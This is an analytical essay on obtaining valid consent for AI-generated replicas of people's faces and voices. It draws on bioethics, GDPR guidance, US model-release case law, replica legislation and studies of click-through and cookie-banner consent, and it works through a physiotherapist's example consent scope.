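Not every mistake is this serious. In *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, the bioethicists Horng and Grady treat the therapeutic misconception as always a problem, because the participant has mistaken research for treatment, which is a different kind of activity. How much it matters to misjudge the odds of a benefit or side effect depends on the size of the error and the person's circumstances. A violinist who underestimates the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips has made a grave error, though the same error might matter much less to someone else. Likewise, Ana may not mind finding out that she underestimated how many people would see her calf-stretch video, but a colleague hiding from a violent former partner would mind very much.

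A better explanation can reduce misunderstanding. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reports a randomised experiment in which 74 people received an explanation that presented a hypothetical trial as science rather than care, and 80 people in a control group did not. The first group scored 24.9 on a scale of misconception, and the control group scored 30.9. Willingness to take part was 52.4% in the first group and 56.3% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in willingness, and its participants were not deciding about their own treatment. Still, it gives providers little reason to fear that a frank explanation will deter most people from enrolling.

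If valid consent requires substantial understanding, the medical figures imply that researchers have enrolled many people without valid consent. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) rejects autonomous authorisation as the test for clinical research and argues that researchers who treat participants fairly may rely on the agreement of someone who still misunderstood. This is a sensible reason not to blame a provider for a misunderstanding that it took care to prevent, but a poor reason to keep generating videos after Ana says that she thought she was agreeing to only one. The provider then knows that she never authorised the others, and it can easily stop making them.

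### Voluntariness

Ana's grant is weak because the clinic that asked for it also pays her. The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer's request without fearing the consequences. It accepts their consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences. Its example is an employer that lets a crew film in part of an office and gives anyone who prefers not to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere. Ana's case would be comparable if the clinic could use a willing colleague, an actor or an animated figure instead, and refusing had no effect on her hours or her appraisal. If she enrols because the manager plainly expects it, her agreement is closer to that of the child in the principal's office than to permission.

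Performers are under more pressure, because appearing on camera is their job. In 2023 a film extra, Alexandria Rubalcaba, told NPR that a Disney production had sent her and other extras for face and body scans, and that nobody had told her whether or how the studio would use her replica. An extra who refuses a scan may lose the day's work, and perhaps the next booking. The GDPR's rule against bundling helps to separate the request for a replica from the offer of work. The EDPB's example is a photo-editing app that won't work unless users share their location for advertising, even though photo editing needs neither. Similarly, a scene needs the extra in front of the camera that day, but it rarely needs a replica for reuse in later productions. The studio should ask for the replica separately and pay for the day's work even if the extra refuses.

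A single extra has little power to insist on this, so unions negotiate over it. Pistilli and Trevelin mention agreements between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, which let actors opt in or out, though they find it unclear how well these agreements protect actors. A provider cannot negotiate pay or working conditions, but it can let a person decline in private, so that an employer sees only that no avatar is available.

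Payment does not by itself make consent involuntary. The EDPB allows incentives as long as someone who refuses loses only the incentive, like a shopper who goes back to receiving general discounts instead of personal ones. It is harder to say when losing a discount amounts to a penalty. Amaxopoulou's *Giving yourself away for training?* examines services that let users either pay for privacy or use a free version that trains on their data. An avatar service could offer the same choice with faces. Choosing the free version would then be a weaker sign of agreement from someone who couldn't afford the paid one than from someone who could.

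### Capacity, children and parents

Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task. A patient may therefore be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or be able to decide this week but not the next. Consent to more open-ended uses requires more capacity. One of Ana's patients, recovering from a stroke, might be able to consent to appearing in a short film for the clinic's waiting room but not be able to weigh up a voice replica that relatives or strangers could make speak.

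No app can assess a person's capacity to consent through a camera, so providers use age as a rough substitute. Under the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows it. Below that age, the holder of parental responsibility must give or authorise consent. The EDPB expects the company to check this more carefully as the risk rises. An email to the parent may be enough when the risk is low, but when it is high the company might ask for a one-cent bank transfer with a note confirming parental responsibility. A replica that other people can operate is a high-risk case, and a 14-year-old who is old enough to join a games site is not necessarily ready to license their face. Google's minimum age of 18 for avatars is reasonable.

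A parent's permission solves only part of the problem. *Paediatric biobanking for health* notes that parents are also prone to the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment, so a parent's signature does not guarantee understanding. A parent may also earn money from the child's appearances. American research rules generally require the child's own agreement as well as the parent's permission when the child is old enough to give it. A provider could adopt the same rule and treat a child's refusal as final.

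According to the EDPB, a parent's consent remains valid after the child reaches the age of digital consent unless the young person withdraws it, and the company must tell them that they can. This gives the young person more control than Shields v. Gross, where a New York court held the actress Brooke Shields to a release her mother had signed. But the EDPB's approach still treats silence as agreement, and someone turning 18 may not know that a replica of their ten-year-old self exists. A safer rule is for the parent's consent to lapse at 18 unless the young person renews it.

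### Open-ended outputs

All these conditions assume that somebody can describe what the person is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin deny that this is possible with generative systems, and describe three problems. The scope problem, which they illustrate with the voice actor, is that nobody can foresee everything the model might produce. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. They argue that it can hardly be specific when even the developers cannot predict the outputs, or informed when most people cannot follow how the model works.

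The temporality problem is that the arrangement has no natural end. A model remains influenced by a person's data, developers keep changing the model, and its outputs may become training data for other models. Even if Ana understood the system when she enrolled, that understanding would be outdated once the provider added singing or a new language. Whether she could withdraw her data is a separate problem.

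The autonomy trap is that consenting now can reduce a person's control later. Patients who have watched 50 videos of a cheerful, tireless Ana may expect the same from her in person, and the clinic may decide it needs fewer physiotherapists.

One reply is that people can knowingly agree to something open-ended. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person may authorise someone else to act within general guidelines, and a patient can even authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. The patient does not have to foresee those decisions, but must understand that she is handing them over, and to whom. This answers the claim that open-ended consent is impossible in principle. It is less reassuring in practice, because a stranger who types a prompt does not owe Ana the professional duties that a doctor owes a patient.

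The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill offer a stronger reply in their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, which treats consent as a waiver. Ordinary norms forbid people to cut each other open. A patient who consents to an operation sets that norm aside for one surgeon and one purpose, and it stays in force against everyone else. She needs to know which norm she is waiving, but she doesn't need to know every fact about the operation. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves mention this view near the end of their chapter, citing Catherine Flick, who applied it to information technology.

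In Ana's case, the norm is that nobody may put words in her mouth. She waives it so that the clinic's staff can generate exercise instructions for the clinic's own patients. The scope problem then looks less daunting, because all other outputs, including the painkiller advertisement, fall outside the waiver. This approach works when the purpose of a depiction fits in a sentence and the details matter little to the person, as with exercise demonstrations, the narration of a named book, or a firm's fire-safety training. It works badly where the details matter most. An actor who lends his voice to "a villain in a video game" has waived the norm for that role, but may still be appalled by what the villain says. A waiver for any purpose is clear but gives the person no protection, so Pistilli and Trevelin are right to object to that kind of grant.

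Biobanks faced the problem of unknown future uses before generative systems did, because they store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has yet designed. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the main solutions. Study-specific consent covers one defined project and becomes impractical when samples last for decades. Broad consent covers future research with few restrictions and without asking donors again. This is efficient but leaves donors poorly informed, so a biobank has to add safeguards and keep telling them what it is doing. Dynamic consent lets donors change their preferences as new studies come up.

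Broad consent suits depiction less well than it suits medical research. A medical study usually reports results for a whole group, so a donor who dislikes the study is not named in it, whereas a replica always singles the person out. Broad consent is therefore acceptable only where the person is incidental and what they seem to do matters little. An extra could reasonably agree to appear in the street crowds of one television series without seeing each scene, if someone at the studio is responsible for keeping the crowd out of anything degrading.

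Dynamic consent is more useful because the system can ask Ana herself about cases at the edge of a waiver, such as the Polish video. It also solves much of the temporality problem, since the provider can ask again whenever the system gains an ability she had not considered. Pistilli recommended a similar approach in a July 2025 article, in which permission evolves with a system's capabilities and people have detailed control over how the system may transform their data.

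The drawback is consent fatigue, as Alexiou and colleagues warn. If ten colleagues each request one video a day, Ana gets 50 questions in a working week and will soon approve them without reading them. The system should ask her only about requests that her earlier decisions don't cover. Alexiou and colleagues also ask what happens to a donor who never responds. If Ana doesn't respond, the sensible default is to continue existing uses and hold the new one until she does.

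The autonomy trap is a weaker objection than the other two, because every long contract limits later choices and people can still validly sign one. It is, however, a reason to set an end date for the consent and to warn the person that the replica may compete with them for work.

Neither a waiver nor repeated questions can do much to make consent valid for an avatar that talks to people live. Suppose the clinic wants Ana's replica to answer patients' questions on its website at night. Every answer would fall within the purpose she agreed to, but any of them could be one she would never give, and there would be no time to ask her. She could give valid consent to a replica that reads out answers she has approved. If the system composes its own answers, she can only knowingly accept the risk of being misrepresented, and her employer should not be the one asking her to.

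## Writing the limits of the permission

A waiver protects Ana only if its wording makes the limits of the permission clear. Photographers and advertisers have drafted such waivers for more than a century, and American courts have had to rule on what the wording covered. The models in those cases had at least posed for the pictures themselves, but the person who requests a digital replica also chooses the pose, so the wording matters even more.

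### How courts have read model releases

Abigail Roberson of Rochester, New York, was 18 when she sued a flour company for putting her portrait on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The posters, headed "Flour of the Family", hung in shops and saloons, and she fell ill after people who recognised her jeered at her. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), the state's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no precedent for a right of privacy and feared that creating one would invite lawsuits over any unwelcome comment on a person's looks or habits. He added that the legislature could forbid advertisers to use people's pictures without their consent.

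The legislature did so at its next session, after a public outcry that Kornstein (2006) describes in *The Roberson Privacy Controversy*. Since 1903, using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent has been a misdemeanour in New York. The person can also sue for damages and for an order stopping the use. According to Rosenthal and Werbin's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* (2018), the criminal provision had not changed by then. Advertisers now had to get a signature, but the statute set no rules for the release's contents, so a release with no limits was enough.

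Georgia's highest court disagreed with Parker. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), it unanimously held that Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, had a right of privacy and could sue over a newspaper advertisement. The advertisement showed his portrait beside a picture of a shabby, sickly man, with a caption in which Pavesich seemed to recommend an insurance company from which he had never bought a policy. The company's agent had got the negative from Pavesich's photographer.

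They also explained that a waiver of privacy extends only as far as its purpose requires: "It may be waived for one purpose and still asserted for another". Someone who runs for office gives up privacy in matters that bear on their fitness for it, and keeps it in everything else. Manson and O'Neill defended a similar view of consent a century later. It implies that whatever a permission leaves out stays forbidden.

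That rule did not help Brooke Shields, because the releases signed for her left nothing out. In 1975, when she was ten, her mother accepted a $450 fee and signed two releases for a photographer taking nude pictures of Shields for a Playboy Press book. The releases allowed him, and anyone acting with his permission, to publish the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever", even with Shields "distorted in character, or form", and waived any right to inspect or approve the result. Five years later some of the pictures appeared in a French magazine, and Shields, by then a well-known actress, sued to prevent further use.

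In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court ruled against Brooke Shields. Judge Simons, writing for the majority, held that the 1903 statute let a parent consent for a child and that the child could not revoke that consent. The photographer remained barred only from using the pictures in pornographic publications, a limit he had accepted at trial. Judge Jasen, dissenting, pointed out that Shields, by then 17, was trying to stop only future uses, and argued that protecting children mattered more than protecting trade.

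Simons replied to concerns about harsh results that a parent could limit the uses in the release, since a photographer's immunity is no broader than the consent he holds. Shields lost under the same principle that let Pavesich win, because Shields's mother had signed a release with no limits. A company holding such a release today could argue that the phrase about distortion lets it use the pictures in a video generator.

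Such broad wording had commercial reasons. Simons stressed that child modelling needed certainty. A photographer who sells a picture for twenty years can't know who will buy it or easily find the model each time. This argument is weaker for an enrolled person, whom the provider can usually reach through an app.

### Sensitive-use clauses

Avril Nolan never signed a release. In 2011 a photographer took her picture for a magazine feature on New Yorkers' musical interests, and later sold it to Getty Images, a stock agency that licenses pictures to publishers and advertisers. New York's Division of Human Rights then licensed the picture for a 2013 campaign against discrimination. Nolan, who does not have HIV, learned from an acquaintance on Facebook that her picture was in a newspaper next to the words "I AM POSITIVE (+)".

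In *Nolan v State of New York* (2018), Justice Angela Mazzarelli recounted that Getty had stated in an emailed receipt that the model had signed a release. The Division had heard the same by telephone. Mazzarelli's court held that the advertisement was defamatory, and the state had to pay $125,000, according to Gay City News' *$125,000 Damage Award for Photo's Use in HIV Bias Ad*. Nolan's claim under the 1903 statute failed because the court held that the statute did not apply to the state when it carried out its own public functions.

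Nolan sued Getty separately, and the company argued that it had no duty to investigate every release in its database. In *Nolan v Getty Images (US), Inc* (2014), Justice Anil Singh refused to dismiss the case and left that question for a later stage, but the two sides settled. *State Court Affirms Model's Right to Sue for Unauthorized Use*, a post on the legal blog Art Leonard Observations, suggests that the buyer probably licensed the picture through an automated process that involved nobody at Getty. The claim about a release looked like a fact when it reached the Division, but it was only an attestation, and it was false. A provider that imports likenesses from elsewhere should therefore store the grant itself, with its limits, and not just a database entry reading "release: yes".

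Even a genuine release might not have made the advertisement acceptable, since a woman who lets companies use her portrait has not obviously agreed to appear as someone with HIV. Stock agencies handle such cases with sensitive-use clauses, which limit how a buyer may present the model. Getty's licence barred any use "that would be unflattering or controversial to a reasonable person" unless a notice explained that the picture was illustrative and the person was a model. The Division printed no such notice, and the employee who bought the picture had not read the licence.

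A clause like this is useful because nobody has to foresee HIV campaigns, debt advice or whatever comes next. But the buyer, who wants to use the picture, decides whether a use is sensitive. The test also refers to a reasonable person rather than the model. Most people would hardly find a beer advertisement controversial, but a model who doesn't drink for religious reasons might find it intolerable. A notice works for still photographs because it cancels the suggestion that the model has the condition. It would do little for Ana, because she is a physiotherapist at the clinic, and a patient who follows bad advice in her voice gets hurt even if there is a notice.

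A licence that doesn't mention editorial use may leave the person depicted unprotected, regardless of the Georgia court's rule about silence. Rosenthal and Werbin describe a magazine that used a stock photo to illustrate an article about a girl who got drunk at a party. The model, who had nothing to do with the events, lost in New York's highest court because the picture had a real relationship to a newsworthy article.

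### Contracts for digital replicas

Agreements about replicas have to limit what the person appears to do as well as where the result is shown. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated such terms with the advertising industry in its 2025 Commercials Contracts, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Explaining right of publicity*. A producer must get a performer's written consent, and must give them 48 hours' notice before creating or using a replica of them. An actor who agreed to a scan last year should therefore still hear about a new use. If the replica replaces in-person work, the performer receives 1.5 times the union's standard session fee, which gives producers less incentive to replace the actor.

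Many people who appear on camera have no union to negotiate for them. California's AB 2602, signed in September 2024, protects them by making some contract clauses unenforceable. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, identifies it as section 927 of the state's Labor Code. A clause fails if three conditions are all met:

- it lets a digital replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
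- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person.

Because the clause fails only if all three conditions are met, a company can save it by avoiding any one of them. It can write a precise clause for an actor with no representation, or a vague one for an actor with a lawyer. Having a lawyer therefore substitutes for a clear description, which is reasonable for a film star but less so for an extra whose lawyer spent ten minutes on the contract. The first condition also leaves a gap. Ana does not speak Polish, so the clinic could argue that a Polish video replaces nothing she would have done in person.

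Courts will have to decide what counts as "reasonably specific". "Marketing purposes" seems too loose, while "thirty-second advertisements for the 2027 spring coats, shown in the United States" seems safe, and many real clauses will fall in between. New York has applied the same three conditions since 1 January 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *How AI, Digital Doubles, and New Laws Are Rewriting Fashion and Beauty*. New York goes further for fashion models. Its Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires a model's consent to AI use to set out the scope, purpose, duration and compensation, but exempts routine retouching.

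The replica laws in California and New York regulate how a contract describes the use, not how long the contract lasts, so a carefully described licence could run forever. Mundy-Jackson notes in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026) that contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights in perpetuity, including for media not yet invented. He asks what would happen if the holders of these rights used them to make deepfakes, or sold them to someone who did. He thinks courts should refuse to honour perpetual licences for deepfakes unless legislators decide otherwise.

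The NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal right over digital replicas in the United States, limits how long a licence can last. In the text that senators introduced in April 2025, a licence from a living adult could last at most ten years. A minor's could last at most five, and would end at 18 in any case. According to Lathrop GPM, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent the bill to the full Senate on 18 June 2026, the last step reported as of December 2026. Ten years is a useful limit on the worst contracts, but it is still a long time for a grant like Ana's, because she could change jobs three times in that period.

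### Edits and new depictions

Many older licences let a company edit or alter photographs, but their drafters did not anticipate that this could include inventing a pose. A lawsuit filed in 2026 may test what counts as editing. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* summarises the complaint. Francheska Pujols, a fashion model, had licensed photographs and videos from agreed shoots to the retailer Rainbow USA and allowed certain modifications. She alleges that Rainbow then used AI to produce images of her in poses, clothes and settings she had never been photographed in or approved, including at least one image that exposed undergarments she had never modelled.

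Pujols is suing under the 1903 New York statute and for false endorsement, unfair competition and defamation. The case is at its earliest stage, so these are only allegations, and its outcome will also depend on the exact wording of her licence. But Rainbow plainly had some consent, so the dispute does not depend on whether it had any.

One way to limit the permission is to allow only edits that still show something the person did in front of the camera. This allows cropping and colour correction but rules out an invented pose, which, as Kirkpatrick argued about deepfakes in general, attributes to someone a performance they never gave. The test is less helpful when a company keeps the pose and changes the coat. Foley & Lardner point out that putting a model's likeness into new outfits can tie her to products she did not choose and affect her future bookings. A licence should therefore deal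 with products separately from poses.

Ana's grant should treat a new language as new content. Lathrop GPM advises companies to separate AI editing of real content from replicas that perform things the person never did, and it counts dubbing and translation as editing. That makes sense for an actor's recorded scene, where the script is fixed and a studio checks the translation. It fits Ana's videos less well because their words are medical instructions, and because the English video was itself generated, so there is no recorded performance to edit.

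### The fields of a scope

Most of these disputes began with something that the written permission left open or that somebody ignored. They suggest that a consent grant should include eight fields.

The *who may generate* field is there because Shields's release extended to anyone acting with the photographer's permission. A grant should name people or a group whose membership the provider can check. *Acts and content* covers what the person may be shown doing, saying and wearing, which is the subject of the dispute between Pujols and Rainbow. *Purpose* is a separate field because the same content can serve different ends. For example, a calf-stretch video could help patients on a clinic's website or advertise elastic bands on a shop's.

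*Audience* mattered in the GirlsDoPorn case, where the women agreed to distribution to private buyers but the videos were posted publicly online. *Territory* is a standard term in advertising licences, but it has little effect online unless somebody restricts access. In Nolan's suit against Getty, Singh followed an earlier ruling that a picture on a website available worldwide is also available in New York. The clinic can limit access to patients with a login much more easily than it can limit access by country.

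*Duration* can depend on a date or an event. In *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Frances P. Tullos* (1955), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the company's right to use an employee's picture in advertisements ended when it dismissed her. The grant should state this so that an employee doesn't need a lawsuit to establish it. *Onward reuse* covers transfers like those of Nolan's portrait, which went from a photographer to an agency to a state government. For replicas, it also covers model training. Lathrop GPM recommends forbidding anyone to put a person's likeness into outside AI tools, or train a model on it, without express consent.

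*Approval before release* is the right that Shields's mother signed away. Nolan got her advertisement withdrawn within a day, but by then it had run in newspapers and on websites. Approval catches mistakes that the other fields don't cover, but a grant should reserve it for new kinds of output to avoid consent fatigue. Payment belongs in the contract but not in this list, since the fee doesn't change which videos the person has allowed.

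The provider also needs a rule for empty fields. Under the Georgia court's approach, an empty field gives no permission. If Ana wants to allow any audience, she should have to choose "any audience" herself. A form that fills in the widest option for her would produce a release like the one that bound Shields.

### Allowing some uses or forbidding some

A grant can list what is allowed and exclude everything else, or list what is forbidden and permit the rest. The journalist Katie Notopoulos tried a very open version of the second approach on Sora when she turned on the setting that let anyone make videos with her likeness. A stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of videos of women with large pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content (quoted in Willison, 2025).

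A list of forbidden content would probably not have caught this video. A pregnant woman is not indecent, and Notopoulos might well have accepted the same picture in a friend's joke. Willison doubts that any classifier (software that sorts content into categories) could protect people from such uses, because there are so many fetishes. The requester's other work revealed the fetish, but none of that work appears in the video.

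A list of allowed content might not have stopped it either, since the stranger could have called it comedy. Letting only people she knew generate depictions of her would probably have worked better than either list, but that limit would not suit everyone. A comedian who wants fans to put her in absurd situations cannot list the situations in advance, so a short list of forbidden content is a reasonable choice for her if she understands that some results will disgust her.

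For most people, a list of forbidden uses leads to false allows whenever somebody invents a use that the depicted person did not think of, while a list of allowed uses leads to false blocks when a colleague asks for something harmless that nobody wrote down. A false block causes a delay, and the person can correct it by saying yes. A false allow may reach an audience before the person knows it exists. Ana's grant should therefore list the allowed uses and require that she be asked about unlisted ones she might accept. A short list of forbidden uses is still worthwhile because it saves her from refusing the same bad ideas every week.

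### Ana's written scope

| Field | Ana's grant |
|---|---|
| Who may generate | Staff of the clinic, each through their own account |
| Acts and content | Ana, in work clothes, demonstrates or explains an exercise from the clinic's exercise sheets, in English |
| Purpose | Helping patients do exercises that a physiotherapist at the clinic has prescribed |
| Audience | Patients with a current treatment plan |
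| Territory | The clinic's rooms and its patient website, behind a login |
| Duration | Until Ana's last working day, and at most one year unless she renews; making and showing the videos both stop then |
| Onward reuse | None: no sale, no sharing outside the clinic, no use in other AI tools, no training |
| Approval before release | Ana watches the first video of each exercise; repeats of an approved script need no new approval |
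| Always refused | Requests from outside the clinic, advertising, named products, diagnoses, anything sexual or demeaning |
| Anything else | The system holds the request and asks Ana; no reply means no |

A request has to fit every field to go ahead, so a single mismatch is enough to stop it.

The permission covers the two-minute calf-stretch video because a member of staff asks for it, the stretch is on the clinic's sheets, and the viewers are patients whose physiotherapist has prescribed it for a sprained ankle. If it is the clinic's first calf-stretch video, Ana watches it before any patient does. After that, colleagues can generate it again with the same script without notifying her.

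The system refuses the painkiller advertisement without asking Ana, because it is advertising and it names a product. The manager could meet the audience and territory limits by showing it only to current patients on a screen in the clinic, but the system would still refuse it. The ban on products also covers an ordinary calf-stretch video with a box of the painkillers on the table, whether or not software would notice the box.

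The Polish video matches the grant in everything except language. Nothing on the refusal list applies, so the system holds the request and sends Ana the script with a translation back into English. The translation won't reveal every error, so she asks a Polish-speaking physiotherapist to listen to the video. She then approves only this script in Polish. If she is on holiday and doesn't reply, her colleague can still give the patients a printed leaflet in Polish, which nobody will mistake for Ana speaking.

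## Asking for permission so that the answer means something

Ana's written scope protects her only if she understood it when she agreed. Most online services would show her the text, or a link to it, next to an "I agree" button and record her click. Courts often treat such a click as a contract. But experiments with software licences, social networks and cookie banners show that a click is weak evidence of what the person knew or wanted.

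### What courts accept as agreement

American lawyers distinguish two ways of attaching terms to a website or a program. With clickwrap, users have to click a button or tick a box to accept the terms. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link, and the company treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them.

The best-known case on browsewrap is Specht v. Netscape, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2002. Several people sued Netscape because its free program SmartDownload allegedly sent the company information about the files they downloaded. Netscape argued that its licence required them to take the dispute to arbitration. But the download page mentioned the licence only below the download button, and visitors had to scroll down to see it. Judge Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the court, held that a reasonably careful person would not have known about the terms,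 and that clicking "download" did not signal agreement to them.

Courts usually enforce clickwrap, even against users who never opened the terms. They check whether users had a fair chance to read the terms and clearly accepted them, but rarely whether users understood them. The click gives what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, but it may not be autonomous authorisation. That is tolerable for an arbitration clause in a software licence, but a provider needs better evidence that Ana agreed to let colleagues make her likeness say things she never said.

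### Terms that almost nobody reads

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

Some economists had argued that this need not matter, because a few buyers who care about the terms are enough to stop competing sellers from offering bad ones. Bakos and colleagues described this "informed minority" hypothesis in a 2009 draft. But one or two shoppers in 1,000 is a very small minority to rely on. The hypothesis would help Ana even less, because careful readers might improve the standard terms that every customer shares, but her scope applies only to her, and no other customer will notice if it allows advertising.

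To test what people would agree to without reading, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 communication students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, according to That's Nonsense's *Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child*. Its terms, adapted from LinkedIn's, required users to hand over their first-born child. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93% agreed.

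No court would enforce that clause, so agreeing to it had no consequences for the students. Skipping the terms is also sensible when most terms are ordinary and refusing means going without the service. But the students who would have objected to the clause clicked the same button as those who would have laughed at it, so a company with only a record of the clicks could not have told them apart.

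### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. European law requires consent for any cookie that a site does not strictly need, and sites usually ask for consent with a banner. These banners are so common that researchers have been able to measure how their design changes people's answers.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different cookie banners to 82,890 visitors of a German shopping website. One version let people allow or refuse each category of cookie. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when all the boxes started empty, and 83.55% accepted when they all started ticked. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites, gave the researchers logs from about 3 million users, in which the figures were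 5.59% and 98.84%. Visitors who saw ticked boxes had no reason to like tracking more than the others did, so the ticks must have produced most of the consent.

The banner's position also affected how many people responded. In another experiment, 37.1% of visitors responded to a box in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. Those who responded typically did so within eight seconds of the page loading. Of 61 people who clicked and then filled in a survey, 44 said they clicked because the notice annoyed them. Very few visitors took the survey, so that share is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with how quickly people responded.

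Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how hiding the option to refuse affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into the sites they were visiting anyway. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while listing individual purposes or companies there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The likely reason is that 93.1% of the interactions never went beyond the first page. Most participants were students, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the wider population.

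The same researchers checked 680 popular British sites that used banners from five large suppliers. They looked at whether consenting took a deliberate act, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three of these minimum conditions. Sites that listed the outside companies receiving data named a median of 315, and reading the descriptions of those companies would have taken about 32 minutes per site.

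In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case against Planet49, which ran an online lottery. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), the court held that a pre-ticked box does not give consent, and that a site must tell users how long its cookies last and whether third parties can access them. Ana's grant has corresponding fields for duration and onward reuse.

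Regulators have since slowly improved the question. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The software sometimes failed to detect that a reject button was missing, so the true shares are probably lower, but the researchers consider it accurate enough to show the trend. Countries whose regulators had published guidance tended to do better (a correlation of 0.62), as did countries with more enforcement cases (0.42). In France, though, the large increase came after the regulator fined Google and Meta, not after it published its recommendations.

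Recent audits still find many defective cookie banners. According to Dimova and colleagues, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) found that 15% of banners were minimally compliant. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), Clarke and Mehrnezhad visited 2,061 sites in May 2026. They found 1,058 notices and judged that half of them broke British rules. A third of the notices offered no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting.

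Some sites also disregard the answer. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, studied 97,000 sites popular in the EU and concluded that 65.4% of those that let users refuse cookies probably collected data despite a refusal. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawler refused cookies on 602 sites, and 62% of them then sent more requests to trackers than before. The median rose only from 16 requests to 18, whereas accepting raised it to 51. Refusing prevented most of the tracking that accepting would have added, but it seldom reduced tracking below its level before the refusal.

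Consent given in one place can also be applied in another before the person has agreed there. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes how browsers send cookies accepted on one site to trackers on other sites before the person has answered the consent request there. A voice sample could be reused in a similar way if two products from one company shared a database and only one of them had asked for permission.

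### What carries over to likenesses

Bundling permissions is as harmful in a request to use someone's likeness as it is in a cookie banner. If an avatar app puts "create my avatar", "let other users generate videos of me" and "use my recordings to improve our models" behind a single button, a click shows only that the person wanted an avatar.

Defaults are probably just as powerful. If the app preselects "everyone" as the people who may use a likeness, many users will leave that setting unchanged. The rule that an empty field gives no permission avoids this, and a similar rule seems to help with cookies. Yu and colleagues loaded 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and counted 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average from the EU countries, where the law requires consent before tracking.

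Cookie-banner fatigue carries over only partly to enrolment. People meet cookie banners many times a day while trying to do something else. Enrolment is rare and takes several minutes of attention, and the person has to look into a camera and speak. The stakes are also easier to grasp, because almost everyone can imagine a video of themselves saying something embarrassing, whereas few can picture what 315 advertising companies do with a browsing history. A consent request at enrolment can therefore include steps that people would not tolerate on a news site.

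This advantage disappears if someone enrols in a hurry. An employee whose manager has booked ten colleagues for avatar recordings in one morning is in much the same position as a visitor who wants to dismiss the banner. Fatigue also returns after enrolment if the provider asks the person to approve one video after another.

### Murky consent

In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) thinks that no redesign will make most consent to the use of personal data meaningful. He criticises both main legal approaches. In the United States, companies often post a notice and treat people who do nothing as having agreed, which he says is no evidence of consent at all. He argues that the European requirement of a clear yes is better, but that people still cannot judge the risks and face requests from thousands of organisations. Simplifying the notices does not help, because short notices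 leave out what matters and complete ones are too long to read.

In a post on TeachPrivacy, he writes that even he cannot make thoughtful choices about his own data after a quarter of a century of studying privacy. He would need to question the engineers and examine the algorithms at thousands of companies.

Solove would keep consent because he thinks people should be free to trade their data for a discount. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving the company only a weak, restricted licence that regulators can overturn. The company would also have duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risks.

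Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) reply in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* that consent looks hopeless because the law has never required genuine consent. They propose a standard of demonstrably informed consent, under which the company that writes the terms would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential ones. They argue that companies can afford this, since they already use comprehension checks in online ethics training. Such checks are a deliberate kind of friction, Frischmann and Benesch's term for design features such as a delay before posting, a prominent notice, or a question that tests whether someone understands what a click will do.

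In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) had 293 parents of young children read a learning app's privacy policy in one of six randomly assigned designs. The parents then took a six-question quiz from memory and decided whether to consent. They needed at least five correct answers to pass. In three of the designs, parents who failed could review the policy and retake the quiz once, and those who failed again could not consent.

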